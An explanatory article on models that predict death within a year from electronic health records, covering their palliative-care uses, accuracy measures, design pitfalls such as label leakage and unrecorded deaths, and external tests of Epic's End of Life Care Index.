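# Predicting death within a year from patient records: how accurate a model must be, and when it should abstain

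## What does a one-year mortality model predict, and what is it used for?

A one-year mortality model estimates the probability that a patient will die within twelve months of a given moment, usually hospital admission. It uses the patient's electronic health record (EHR), which includes diagnoses, tests, drugs, visits and notes. Hospitals use these models mostly to find patients who might want to discuss their care while there is still time to change it.

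Suppose a hospital admits a 79-year-old woman with worsening heart failure. Software uses her record to estimate a 38% risk that she will die within a year, and when her physician next opens the chart, a prompt suggests a conversation about her wishes. *Absence of Medical Record Documentation of Advance Care Planning Status* describes something similar in nine emergency departments in northeast Pennsylvania. Their software, from the records company Epic, multiplies values for age, cancer, kidney failure, test results, medications and other factors by fixed weights and adds the products. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−LP), then converts the sum, LP, to a number between 0 and 1. A sum of −0.49 gives 0.38. A score of 30 or more automatically triggers an advisory, so if the score is a percentage, this woman's physician would get one.

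The 38% is a frequency. If the model is sound, about 38 of every 100 patients with that score die within the year, but we can't tell from the score whether she will be one of them. Nor can we tell when in the year she might die or from what cause, because the model counts all deaths within the year the same way. The score is based on earlier patients under the care they happened to receive, so it is no guide to how she would do on a different treatment.

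The woman's 38% risk also depends on the model, because the model determines which patients count as similar to her. Taseen and Ethier (2021), in *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, trained several models on the same admissions to a two-site university hospital in Sherbrooke, Quebec. One used only four variables (age, sex, admitting service and type of admission), and another used 244, including diagnoses. The small model in effect compares the woman with everyone of about her age and sex who came in the same way to the same service, and the large one compares her with a much narrower group. They could easily give her different risks, and both could be right, because each could match the death rate in its own group.

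### Why a year, and why death

Models predict death within twelve months partly to leave time to arrange care. Avati, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Improving palliative care with deep learning*, describe a Stanford model that scores every inpatient each night for the palliative care team, which specializes in comfort and quality of life in serious illness. Patients can have palliative care alongside treatment meant to cure. Avati and colleagues argue that it does the most good when the referral comes three to twelve months before death. With less than three months left, there is too little time to set it up. Beyond twelve months, death is hard to predict, and there are too few specialists to see patients whose needs are distant. In the training data, a patient who died therefore counted as an example only if the prediction date fell within that window.

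The one-year horizon is partly a convention. Lester, Tavabie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recognising dying* that British clinicians describe a person with a progressive terminal illness and less than a year to live as approaching the end of life. *Design of one-year mortality forecast at hospital admission based* (2019) gives expected death within twelve months as the main indicator for including a patient in palliative care. Doctors also screen patients with the "surprise question", which asks whether they would be surprised if the patient died in the next year. Model builders adopted the same horizon. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* (Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 121 studies, 80 of which predicted an outcome within a set time. Eighteen of those 80 used exactly one year, slightly more than used any other window.

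Before machine learning, there were scores that a clinician could work out by hand. The Palliative Performance Scale requires someone at the bedside to judge how well the patient moves, eats and manages alone. CARING used six simple criteria to find patients at risk of dying within a year, PREDICT refined them, and CriSTAL is an eighteen-item checklist for older people near death. The Hospital One-year Mortality Risk score (HOMR), from Ontario, uses administrative data instead. It gives points for factors such as age, living situation, other illnesses, recent emergency visits and the urgency of the admission, and the total corresponds to a risk. A modified version, mHOMR, keeps nine items that a hospital computer already holds at admission, so nobody has to fill in a form. The newer models differ mainly in how much of the record they use, and the Stanford model has 13,654 inputs.

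Palliative care teams want to know which patients need them. Patient records include dates of death but no field for that need, so the model predicts death instead. Avati and colleagues call this a "proxy problem". The proxy can be wrong in both directions. A patient in pain after a bone marrow transplant may need palliative care and live for decades. Someone who dies in a road accident ten months after a minor operation counts as a death the model should have predicted, though there was no reason to discuss palliative care with them.

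The mismatch may be small among high-scoring patients. The Stanford palliative team reviewed the charts of 50 patients drawn at random from the model's highest-scoring group and judged all 50 suitable for referral, including any who had outlived the year. However, about nine in ten patients in that group did die within the year, and the team did not review low scorers.

*Looking Beyond Mortality Prediction*, a survey of primary care doctors in Boston, did cover low scorers. The doctors judged 284 of their own patients without knowing which ones a one-year mortality tool had flagged. They wanted a serious illness conversation for 123 of the 145 flagged patients (85%) and 56 of the 139 unflagged patients (40%). Only 20 of the 66 doctors invited took part, and a doctor's opinion is an imperfect measure of need. Still, taken with the Stanford review, the survey suggests that a high risk of death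 usually does mean a need for care, while a low risk is weak evidence that there is none. The sample held roughly equal numbers of flagged and unflagged patients by design. In an ordinary practice, unflagged patients would far outnumber flagged ones, so the tool would probably miss more patients who need care.

A model could be trained to predict the need for palliative care directly. Meffert, Rücker and colleagues (2016), in *Identification of hospital patients in need of palliative care*, asked treating physicians in Germany, at each patient's discharge, whether the patient had palliative care needs. They then built a score to identify such patients at admission. The score targets the right outcome, but it learns to miss whatever the physicians overlook. The review *Applications of Machine Learning in Palliative Care* suggests that models should also predict the time to clinical deterioration,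 which is usually more relevant than death for deciding when to start palliative care.

### What hospitals do with the number

The least risky use is to prompt a goals-of-care conversation, in which clinician and patient discuss prognosis, the patient's wishes and the treatment that fits them. In the system that Taseen and Ethier simulated, an alert goes out the night after admission. The physician then raises the subject if it is appropriate and nobody has done so yet, and records the patient's wishes about resuscitation in a code status order. A needless alert takes up clinical time and may lead to an awkward half-hour conversation. Clinicians can also choose whom to talk to without an algorithm. Of the 39 articles on one widely used conversation programme reviewed in *Patient Identification for Serious Illness Conversations* (Baxter, Fromme and Sandgren, 2022), 17 relied mainly on clinical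 triggers such as a diagnosis, and nine on the surprise question.

Triggering a palliative care consultation is a more demanding use, because it takes the time of specialists who are already short-staffed. At Stanford, the palliative team receives the list of flagged patients, and a doctor reviews each history before deciding whether to offer a consultation. Palliative Connect, another EHR-based model, triggers the consultation for medical inpatients, and the patient's own team can decline it.

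Hospice is a bigger step, since in the United States it generally means giving up treatment aimed at cure, and Medicare requires a prognosis of six months or less. A one-year model is poorly suited to this decision. Of the 123 Boston patients whom both the tool and the doctors picked out, the doctors thought only 17 would benefit from a hospice discussion, and the survey's discussion suggests that a model of death within about three months might serve better. A Taipei emergency department score in *Advancing screening tool for hospice needs and end-of-life decision-making process* has a similar limit. In the group it was first checked on, only 44% of patients in the highest risk category died within a year.

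The most serious use is to limit treatment. *Decision tree model to predict one-year survival in ambulatory patients* notes that decisions about cancer drugs already often rest on prognosis, and Lester and colleagues warn that a predicted prognosis can open or close access to services. Errors here are harmful and hard to detect, because if doctors withhold treatment after a poor forecast and the patient dies, the death looks like a correct prediction. Doctors also can't tell from a 38% risk of death whether a particular drug would lower it. Avati and colleagues say that their system makes no automated clinical decision. False alarms become more harmful with each of these uses, so hospitals should demand greater accuracy.

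Much of this use is still only proposed. Zaidi and colleagues reviewed 121 studies, not all of them about mortality, and 21 had reached prospective testing or clinical use. Hospitals have sometimes adopted commercial products before there was much evidence for them. Several medical centres were already using Epic's index when Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran published the first independent validation they knew of, *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model* (2025).

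### The measures, from one table

Taseen and Ethier tested their best model, the one with 244 inputs, on 22,034 hospital stays, and simulated an alert for the tenth of stays with the highest predicted risk. Scaled down to 1,000 patients, the result looks like this. (They counted stays, so some people appear more than once.)

| | Died within a year | Alive after a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 63 | 37 | 100 |
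| Not flagged | 107 | 793 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of scored patients who die within the year, here 170 in 1,000, or 17%. The *decision threshold* is the predicted risk above which the system flags a patient. Taseen and Ethier set it at 47.8% because that produces alerts for 10% of stays, about six a day, which they thought staff could handle. The figure has no clinical meaning of its own. The woman with a 38% risk would get no alert in this system, though she would probably get one in Pennsylvania.

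*Sensitivity*, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of patients who died that the model had flagged (63 of 170, or 37%). *Specificity* is the share of survivors that the model did not flag (793 of 830, or a little over 95%). *Positive predictive value* (PPV), which machine-learning papers call precision, is the share of flagged patients who died within the period (63 of 100). All three depend on the threshold. Lowering it would flag more of the 107 patients whose deaths the model missed, but also more survivors. At a threshold of 10 to 15%, the Sherbrooke system would have sent alerts for more than half of all stays.

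PPV also depends on the base rate, so a PPV measured at one hospital may not hold at another. If sensitivity and specificity stay as in the table but only 70 patients in 1,000 die, the 7% rate in the Stanford data as a whole, the model flags 26 people who die and 41 who survive, and PPV drops from 63% to about 39%. Lester and colleagues cite research that about a third of hospital inpatients are in their last year of life. At that rate, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 80%.

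Accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, is nearly useless here. The model in the table is right for 856 patients in 1,000, but a rule that flags nobody is right for 830.

Two more measures use the predicted risks themselves, so they can't be calculated from the table's counts of flagged and unflagged patients. The *AUC* is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who dies gets a higher predicted risk than one who survives. Random guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and this model reached 0.85. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted and observed risk, so about 20% of patients given a 20% risk should die. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If every risk the Sherbrooke model produces were halved, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but the risks clinicians see would be wrong and the 47.8% threshold would flag almost nobody.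 *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) assesses 32 performance measures on two criteria: whether correct probabilities earn the best expected score, and whether the measure either stays purely statistical or properly weighs the consequences of errors. Only the F1 measure, which is common in machine-learning papers, fails both. It combines PPV with sensitivity and ignores the 793 survivors whom the model correctly did not flag.

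None of these figures measures how many patients benefit from a flag. Of the 100 flagged patients in the table, 63 die within the year, but about 45 of those 63 already had a code status order under ordinary care. An alert would have added something new for only the other 18 or 19, or roughly one alert in five.

Every patient in the table gets a prediction, even if their record contains little data. A model can instead abstain, withholding the predictions most likely to be wrong and leaving those patients to the clinician's judgement.

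## How is such a model built and tested, and what can make it look better than it is?

To build a one-year mortality model, developers take the records of patients whose outcomes are already known and pick a date in each patient's past. They train the model to use only what was recorded up to that date to estimate who would die within the following year. They then test it on patients they left out of training. Some choices in building and testing the model can raise its test score without making it any better for new patients.

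### The steps

To build a model that scores patients like the 79-year-old woman with heart failure, the builders first choose past patients and the moment at which the model would have scored each one. If the hospital plans to score every adult inpatient, they would naturally use every adult admission over several past years. The moment matters because a patient's record grows during a stay. Avati and colleagues scored Stanford inpatients as of their second day, since staff usually enter the first tests and findings within 24 hours.

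Next, the builders turn each record into numbers. A typical input is a count, such as how many times the code for a chest X-ray appears in the past month. Age, sex and test results can go in more or less directly. If nobody ordered a test, its value is missing. Some methods can handle missing values, while others need an estimate in their place.

Builders also need to know whether each patient died within the year. Hospitals record deaths on their own wards but often miss deaths at home or in other hospitals. Some patients are lost to follow-up, meaning that they stop coming and their records don't show whether they moved away or died. Builders can drop these patients, count them as survivors, or use a survival model, which uses each patient's data up to the last contact and assumes that patients who stop coming are about as likely to die as those who stay.

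Training adjusts the model's internal weights to minimize a penalty. The usual penalty, log loss, is −ln(p) for a patient who died and −ln(1 − p) for one who lived, where p is the predicted risk. If the model gives the woman a 38% risk, the penalty is 0.97 if she dies and 0.48 if she lives. Over many similar patients, the average penalty is lowest when p equals the share who actually die, so it makes sense to read the output as a risk.

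Builders usually hold two groups of patients back from training. They use a validation set to choose between versions of the model, and a test set to score the version they chose.

### The Stanford model of 2018

Avati and colleagues' model is a good example because they published their rules for choosing patients and prediction dates in detail, and others later copied the rules to test their effects. Avati's team started with the records of about two million patients treated at Stanford's adult and children's hospitals between 1990 and 2014, and gave each patient a single prediction date. For a patient who had died, they took the earliest visit between three and twelve months before death. For a patient with no recorded death, they took the latest visit at least twelve months before the patient's last one, so that the last visit proved the patient had survived the year. Every patient needed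 a year of earlier history, and the team preferred hospital stays to other visits when choosing the date. This left 221,284 patients, of whom 15,713 had died. The full database held 131,009 patients with a recorded death, so the rules excluded about seven of every eight people who died.

Avati and colleagues divided the year before the prediction date into four windows (0–30, 30–90, 90–180 and 180–365 days before it) and counted how often each code for a diagnosis, procedure, drug or visit appeared in each window. The recent windows are narrower, which gives recent events more weight. This gives thousands of inputs, most of which are zero for any one person; the average patient had 74 nonzero inputs. The model is a deep neural network with 18 layers of 512 units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a simple curve. They chose 18 layers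 after trying networks with 2 to 32.

They tested the network on a random tenth of the patients. Its AUC was 0.93 overall and 0.87 for hospital inpatients, the group the palliative care team can most easily reach. At a PPV of 0.9, its sensitivity was 0.34. Of the 1,606 test patients who died, the model therefore flagged about 546 and missed about 1,060. It also flagged about 61 survivors. This may be a reasonable trade for a short-staffed palliative care team, because nearly every flagged patient is worth reviewing, but it would be a poor way to find everyone who is near death.

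Avati and colleagues also looked at high-scoring patients who had survived the year. Many had a terminal diagnosis or used a lot of health care. One, with a score of 0.91, had rectal cancer that had spread to the liver. The palliative team's chart review adds little evidence about such patients, because probably only about five of the 50 patients it covered had survived the year.

### Choosing patients backwards from death

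The Stanford rules use the outcome to pick the prediction date, but a live system has to make its prediction before anyone knows the outcome. If a man with a long history at the hospital is admitted in January, June and October and dies in December, the rules score him only in January, eleven months before his death. A live system would score him all three times. The rules also drop someone who comes in with a broken hip and never returns, because there is no later visit to prove survival. The test set therefore has fewer of the awkward cases that a live system must score.

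The rules also make the date a clue to whether a patient survived. They take the latest suitable date for survivors, so survivors' dates bunch up in the later years, while deaths are spread more evenly. If the hospital introduced a new code for a routine blood test in 2012, survivors' records would contain it more often than the records of patients who died, and a model could learn that the code predicts survival. The model would do well on a random tenth of the same data, which has the same pattern. But the code would be useless for prediction on the ward, where every new patient would have it. Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021) warn about this type of problem in *Temporal bias in case-control design*.

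Major, Jethani and Aphinyanaphongs (2020), in *Estimating real-world performance of a predictive model*, measured how much the choice of patients matters, using 128,328 admissions to a New York hospital from 2013 to 2017. They built two models of the same type, a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees. For one they copied the Stanford rules, working backwards from the outcome, which kept 23,579 admissions from the first four years. For the other they took admissions as they came and looked forwards a year, which kept 92,148. They counted discharge to hospice as a death in both. They tested each model on a random sample, on new patients from 2016, and finally on the 2017 admissions, which stood in for live use. These are the AUCs that Major and colleagues reported:

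| How patients were chosen | Random test set | New patients from 2016 | 2017 admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backwards from the outcome | 0.895 | 0.854 | 0.832 |
| Forwards from admission | 0.905 | 0.903 | 0.883 |

The models look about equally good on the random test sets. On the 2017 admissions, the backwards model's score falls by 0.063 and the forwards model's by only 0.022. Testing on later patients would have revealed about two thirds of the backwards model's loss, but it made almost no difference to the forwards model's score.

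The remaining difference between the models in 2017, about 0.05, isn't purely an effect of skewed selection, because the forwards model also had more deaths to learn from (4,913, compared with 732 for the backwards model). Major and colleagues credit the extra data with the improvement. For anyone reading a published score, the more important number is 0.063, the amount by which the usual test overstated the backwards model's performance. That figure comes from one hospital, and the gap might be larger or smaller at another.

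Major and colleagues also chose thresholds that gave a PPV of between 20% and 90% in the test set, then applied them to data from 2017. The backwards model's PPV and sensitivity both changed substantially, in directions that depended on the target PPV. The Stanford model's sensitivity of 0.34 at a PPV of 0.9 comes from the same kind of design, with backwards selection and a random test set. The model might perform as well on the ward, but this test is weak evidence that it would.

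Even the forwards test was probably easier than real use, because the 2017 admissions came right after the development data, whereas a hospital must wait at least a year after its last training admission to learn who died within a year.

### Codes entered after the fact

Suppose the woman with heart failure comes in on a Monday and her heart stops on Thursday. After the stay, a coder reads the notes and adds "cardiac arrest" to the list of diagnoses for that stay. If the research database stores the list without times, a model meant to score her risk on Tuesday gets Thursday's arrest as an input. Researchers call this label leakage.

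Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, showed how much label leakage can inflate a model's apparent accuracy, though for death in hospital rather than within a year. They trained three simple models on only the diagnosis codes from 422,534 admissions in MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. All three had an AUC of about 0.97, higher than published models that used much more of the record from the same database. The strongest predictors included codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care encounters, which nobody could have entered in time to be useful.

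The database's documentation warns against using these codes this way. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 well-cited modelling studies that used MIMIC-IV or its predecessor. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome within the same admission, 37 (40%) used the codes anyway. The same mistake can affect a one-year model that scores patients at admission, because deaths in hospital also count as deaths within the year.

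Some databases mark a diagnosis as "present on admission", but coders add that mark afterwards too. Ramadan and colleagues recommend going by the time the record system stored each entry, or using only codes from earlier stays.

A model's accuracy can depend on when it makes its prediction. *Clinical Analytics Prediction Engine (CAPE)* describes another model of death in hospital, which had an AUC of 0.91 on past data and 0.89 in live use at discharge, but only 0.77 at an early point in the stay labelled "Door + 4". Some of that drop is unavoidable, since less is known about a patient who has just arrived. But a paper that reported only the 0.91 would mislead a hospital that wants to act early.

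Information that is available in time can still make the score less useful. In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026), language models predicted death within 90 days from cancer patients' discharge summaries, which also state where each patient went next. Of 121 lung cancer patients who went to hospice, 103 died within the 90 days. A model that picks up the word "hospice" will be right about most of these patients, but their doctors learn nothing new from it, because the decision a prediction might have prompted has already been made. The researchers sensibly kept these patients in their main analysis and removed them in a separate check.

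### Deaths that nobody recorded

Hospitals don't record all of their patients' deaths. HealthDay's *Many Dead Patients Still Listed as Alive in Electronic Health Records* (2023) describes a study, led by Neil Wenger, of 11,698 seriously ill primary care patients in a California health system. According to The Hospitalist, 30.8% of the patients died over two years, but only 25% were recorded as dead.

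Missing deaths can make a model look worse or better than it is, depending on which deaths are missing. Scaled down to 1,000 patients, the study has 308 deaths, of which only 250 are recorded, so 58 dead people count as survivors. Suppose a model flags 100 patients and 80 of them die. Its true PPV is 80% and its true sensitivity is 26% (80 of 308). If deaths are missing at random, about 15 of the 80 correct flags look like false alarms, and the apparent PPV falls to 65%. But people whose deaths go unrecorded may often be those who rarely visit the hospital, and their thin records may give them low scores. If all 58 missing deaths are among unflagged patients, the PPV stays at 80% and the apparent sensitivity rises to 32% (80 of 250), because 58 patients the model failed to flag are counted as survivors.

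Calibration suffers in both cases, and testing won't detect this. If a fifth of deaths were missing at random, a model would learn to predict a risk of about 31% for patients whose true risk is 38%. It would still look well calibrated, because the test data would be missing the same share of deaths.

The Stanford rule that a survivor must have a later visit only partly guards against this. According to *Patient characteristics and health system encounters of decedents not marked deceased*, a later paper from the same California group, 80% of the patients whose deaths the record had missed had an encounter or appointment outstanding after they died. If a model's builder counted unattended appointments as visits, some of these dead patients would be labeled as survivors.

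Major and colleagues combined the hospital's own death records, purchased data based on Social Security files, and discharges to hospice, and at least two of these sources confirmed most outcomes. They excluded 11,514 of the 29,382 admissions in the 2017 test because the outcomes were unknown. Of the rest, 13.7% died within the year. If all the excluded patients had survived, the rate would be 8.3%, and the true rate is probably between the two. A higher base rate raises PPV, so the exclusion may help explain why the forwards model usually did better in 2017 than on its own test sets.

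### Models that read notes and whole histories

The Stanford network counts codes and does not use doctors' and nurses' notes. Newer models use them as well. In *Enhance the after-discharge mortality rate prediction via learning from the medical notes* (2026), a study of patients with kidney failure, adding notes raised the AUC by about 0.1 for predicting death within periods of 15 days to a year after discharge. Discharge summaries and nursing notes helped most.

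*EVIGEN* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate model, EviGen. It cuts a patient's discharge notes into passages of about 200 tokens (word fragments) and turns each passage and diagnosis code into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. During training, the system learns search vectors that each pick out a type of evidence that predicts death. It uses only the search vectors that fit the patient, and a small network estimates the risk from the passages they find. A language model is used only afterwards, to write an explanation that must quote the record. EviGen's AUC for predicting death within a year of discharge was 0.871.

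Li and colleagues also gave whole records to four general language models and asked them to predict death without further training. The best, Qwen3-32B, had an AUC of 0.831. Three of the four had accuracies below 50%, in a group where predicting survival for everyone would have been right 59% of the time. They ranked patients fairly well but gave badly calibrated risks. All four are well behind the best models of late 2026, so these scores probably understate what a current model could do. A small language model that Li and colleagues trained further on the same patients had an AUC of 0.881, slightly better than EviGen's, but it needed at least 35 hours of computing on graphics processors, while EviGen needed less than half an hour.

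Li and colleagues chose their patients in a way that makes all of these scores hard to apply in a hospital. They scored each patient at the last discharge in the record, but nobody knows on the day of a discharge whether it will be the last. They also required at least three discharge notes and frequent stays. As a result, 40.7% of their 13,394 patients died within a year, against 8.5% of admissions in the New York data. A model with a sensitivity and a specificity of 80% would have a PPV of 73% at Li's death rate and 27% at New York's.

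Other new models use a patient's whole history in order. Rao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe one for heart failure, TRisk, in *A transformer-based survival model for prediction of all-cause mortality*. TRisk is a transformer, the type of network that language models use. It takes a dated sequence of diagnoses, drugs and procedures, with the patient's age at each. Rao and colleagues trained it on patients from 1,063 English general practices and tested it on 99,382 patients from 355 others. They measured its accuracy with the C-index, which is similar to an AUC for survival times and gives the chance that, of two patients, the one with the higher score dies sooner. For death within three years, TRisk's C-index was 0.845, compared with 0.728 for an established heart-failure score that they adapted to routine records. A random forest that used the same codes as TRisk reached 0.754, which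 suggests that much of the gain comes from how the transformer uses the sequence. For death within one year, at a threshold of 50%, TRisk's sensitivity was 27 percentage points higher than the established score's and its PPV 13 points higher.

Cardiac arrest contributed more to TRisk's predictions than any other event, and it was one of the codes that revealed the outcome in the Boston data. In TRisk it should be a legitimate predictor, because the model uses only the history up to the moment of prediction and many people survive an arrest. But this depends on the dates in the records being right.

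Developers first train a record foundation model on very large numbers of patient histories to predict the next event, much as a language model predicts the next word, and then apply it to particular outcomes. *Autoregressive EHR Foundation Models with Multimodal Inputs* (2026) uses such a model to estimate the risk of death in intensive care. The model starts from a patient's history up to admission, generates events until the simulated patient dies or leaves the unit, and repeats this 20 times. If 7 of the 20 simulated patients die, the estimated risk is 35%. With only 20 runs, the estimate can change only in steps of five percentage points.

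There is little evidence yet on how well these models predict death within a year. That model's mortality test covers only intensive care, and *Pretraining EHR Foundation Models with Patient-Aware Sampling* (2026) tests predictions of death in intensive care and in hospital. *Building the EHR Foundation Model via Next Event Prediction* (2025) comes closer, because its tests include survival twelve months after a cancer diagnosis. Its model was trained on about 200 million events from the records of 1.2 million patients. But patients diagnosed with cancer are a much narrower group than patients admitted to hospital, so a good result on that test would not show how well the model works on an ordinary ward.

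### How many models anyone tests elsewhere

Testing a model on patients from another hospital, called external validation, can reveal mistakes present in both the training data and the builders' own test data, but few builders do it. *Development of tools for all-cause mortality prediction in heart failure patients* (Aerts, Rosengren and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 56 studies, published since 2009, of models that predict death between one month and five years ahead. Only 13 of the 56 (23%) reported an external validation, even though the reviewers counted any separate hospital or patient group as external. In palliative care, *Applications of Machine Learning in Palliative Care* found that only one of 22 studies had validated a model prospectively, on patients the researchers followed from then on.

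The heart-failure studies are also hard to compare. They used 18 terms for the condition, and Aerts and colleagues could not match the patients in 36 studies to the categories in current guidelines. The studies ranged in size from 117 to 35,732 patients. The reviewers used a standard checklist to rate the risk of bias as low in 21 studies, unclear in 21 and high in 14. Some of the unclear ratings may reflect poor reporting rather than poor work, since the reviewers could judge only what the papers described.

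Machine-learning models and conventional statistical models had largely overlapping scores for periods of six to eighteen months, which include the one-year horizon. Machine learning did better at predicting death within six months, but very few conventional models attempted that. When a paper tried several models, Aerts and colleagues took the best-scoring one. If a paper's researchers choose that model by its score on the test set, some of its lead is luck, and the published score will usually be a little too high.

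## How accurate are the models on new patients, and how do doctors compare?

One-year mortality models are usually less accurate on new patients than in their developers' own tests, and the size of the drop depends on the patients. Epic's End of Life Care Index is a good case study because several medical centres use it and three research teams have checked its scores against deaths among their own patients.

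The index is a logistic regression, a weighted sum like the Pennsylvania software, and gives a score from 0 to 100. Epic intended it for all adults, and labels a score below 15 low risk, 15 to 44 medium and 45 or more high. Only Epic's customers can read its documentation, but Gensheimer and colleagues, who had access at Stanford, report that Epic chose 15 so that the medium and high groups together would contain about half of all deaths, and 45 so that a quarter of the high-risk group would die within the year. Epic's own tests at three sites gave AUCs of 0.89 to 0.90.

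According to the documentation, the score is not a calibrated risk, so a score of 38 doesn't mean a 38% chance of death. The independent tests show how far the score can be from the actual chance of death.

### Older adults living in the community

Erica Frechman and colleagues published the largest of these tests in 2025. They followed 215,731 people aged 65 or over who lived in the community and used one health system in the southeastern United States. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2.7% of these people died within a year and that the index had an AUC of 0.82.

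The study's PPV of 22% applies to the high-risk cut-off of 45, where sensitivity was 23% and specificity 98%. At the cut-off of 15, sensitivity rose to 57% and the PPV fell to 12%. These figures are enough to work out roughly how many people, and how many deaths, fell into each of Epic's groups:

| Epic's label | Score | People | Deaths within a year | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 45 or more | 6,100 | 1,300 | 22% |
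| Medium | 15 to 44 | 21,600 | 2,000 | 9% |
| Low | Below 15 | 188,000 | 2,500 | 1.3% |
| Everyone | | 215,700 | 5,800 | 2.7% |

The high-risk group made up just under 3% of the people and had a little less than a quarter of the deaths. More people died in the low-risk group because it was 30 times larger. If the health system offered a conversation only to the high-risk group, it would reach about 1,300 of the 5,800 people in their last year and about 4,800 others. If it offered one to everyone with a score of 15 or more, it would reach about 3,300 of the 5,800 and more than 24,000 people who would survive the year.

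A woman with a score of 38 would be in the medium group, where about 9% died. Her own risk is probably higher, since she is near the top of the group, but likely well below 38%, so a physician who read the score as a percentage would badly overestimate her risk.

The PPV of 22% looks close to the 25% that Epic aimed for, but the base rates differ. In Epic's development data only about 1.5% of people died within a year. A group in which 25% die has about 22 times the odds of death that Epic's patients had overall. In the southeastern data, the step from 2.7% to 22% multiplies the odds by only about 10. If a high-risk score had been as informative there as in Epic's data, about 38% of the high-risk group would have died. (This assumes that Epic's two figures describe the same patients.)

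Deaths missing from the health system's records may account for part of the shortfall. About 4% of Americans aged 65 or over die each year, compared with 2.7% in this study. A lower rate is expected in a study of people living in the community, because nursing-home residents die at much higher rates. But if the records also missed some deaths, the true PPV is probably higher than 22%.

IMPACT Collaboratory's *Career Development Awardee Frechman explores Epic End of Life Care Index* (2025) reports that the index did best in older people and in those with more contact with the health system. The link with contact makes sense, since people who rarely see a doctor have little in their records. Frechman's team recommended recalibrating the index locally so that it gives direct estimates of risk.

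### Patients with cancer

Oncologists at Stanford noticed that some of the index's scores for their patients seemed wrong, so Gensheimer and colleagues tested it on 1,399 adults with metastatic cancer who visited outpatient clinics in 2021 and 2022. Of the 1,283 whose one-year survival was known, 297 (23%) died within the year. The index had an AUC of 0.73, lower than the 0.86 Epic reported for cancer patients.

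The cut-off of 45 put 484 of the 1,283 patients (38%) in the high-risk group, compared with 3% of the older adults in the Southeast. Of those 484, 186 died within the year, a PPV of 38%. This is higher than the PPV in the Southeast only because death was much more common among these patients. Patients who died were about twice as likely to have a high score as patients who lived (63% against 30%), compared with more than ten times as likely in the Southeast.

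Much of the index's accuracy in a general population probably comes from separating people with a serious illness from people without one, which doesn't help in a clinic where everyone has metastatic cancer. Doctors there need to know which cancers are progressing quickly. The index doesn't use the stage of a cancer, because hospitals don't reliably record it in a form that software can read.

Gensheimer and colleagues also scored the same patients with a model that Stanford had built for metastatic cancer and had used since 2020. It has 4,279 inputs, including phrases from doctors' notes and radiology reports, and its AUC was 0.82. For a fair comparison, they set its cut-off so that it also flagged 484 patients. They give its PPV as 0.65, but this must be a mistake, because 65% of 484 is 315 and only 297 patients died. The reported sensitivity of 75% means that about 223 of the flagged patients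 died, which gives a PPV of about 46%. The study's *Supplemental Results* support the lower figure, with PPVs of 40% for the Stanford model and 35% for Epic's index when patients lost to follow-up are counted as alive.

For the same number of flags, the Stanford model found about 37 more of the 297 patients who died. This advantage is real but far smaller than the reported 0.65 suggests. Some of it comes from testing the model in the health system that supplied its training data, and Gensheimer and colleagues say that the model would not work well at another hospital.

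The Stanford model also uses clinicians' judgments. A billing code for an advance care planning conversation was among the five inputs that most lowered predicted survival for 406 of the 1,399 patients, and a code for a palliative care visit was among them for 80. As with the discharge summaries that mentioned hospice, a flag based partly on these codes adds less because the clinicians have already acted.

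A team at Northwestern University tested the index on 871 hospital patients with cancer and got an AUC of 0.71 for predicting death within six months. In Liu's summary of the study, 45.9% of patients with a score above 40 died, compared with 16.3% of the rest. Those rates imply a sensitivity of about 67% and a specificity of about 69%, much like the results at Stanford.

### Why AUCs from different populations cannot be ranked

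An AUC depends on the patients as well as the model, because it measures how often the model gives a higher risk to someone who died than to someone who survived. If many of the survivors are young and healthy, most of these comparisons are easy.

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients exactly the right risk of dying within a year: 1% for 800 patients, 10% for 150 and 40% for 50. About 43 die, and the model's AUC is 0.85. If the same model is tested on only the 200 sicker patients, its AUC falls to 0.69 because the test no longer includes the 800 easiest patients, even though the model still gives everyone exactly the right risk.

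This limits what we can conclude from the index's AUCs of 0.89 in Epic's tests, 0.82 in the Southeast and 0.73 at Stanford. Epic designed the index for adults of all ages, and if its test patients were equally varied, they included many young people who were very unlikely to die. Frechman's team included only patients 65 or older, and Gensheimer's only patients with metastatic cancer. The AUC would probably have fallen with each narrower group even if the index had worked equally well everywhere. Likewise, the index in the Southeast and Stanford's own model both had an AUC of 0.82, but Stanford's model had the harder task. The meaningful comparison is on the same 1,283 patients, where Stanford's model had an AUC of 0.82 and Epic's index 0.73.

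Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 studies that tested Epic's prediction tools outside the company, covering more than 2.3 million patients. For the End of Life Care Index, they pooled the southeastern, Stanford and Northwestern studies into an AUC of 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 0.83). Two of the three studies included only cancer patients, and the Northwestern team predicted death within six months, not a year. The three results differ so much that the pooling method gives them nearly equal weight, so the 871 patients at Northwestern count for almost as much as the 215,731 in the Southeast. Instead of 0.76, a hospital that scores all its older patients should expect an AUC closer to 0.82, and an oncology clinic should expect one closer to 0.72.

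Patel and colleagues also pooled Epic's own figures for the index and got an AUC of 0.89, with an interval that doesn't overlap the one around their estimate. They found the same pattern for Epic's models of sepsis and unplanned readmission. They list possible causes, including models fitted too closely to the development data, different patients, and changes over time, but the review can't separate them. Most of the studies in it did not report calibration. The review may also overstate the tools' accuracy, because it left out papers that gave no AUC, and researchers may be less likely to publish poor results.

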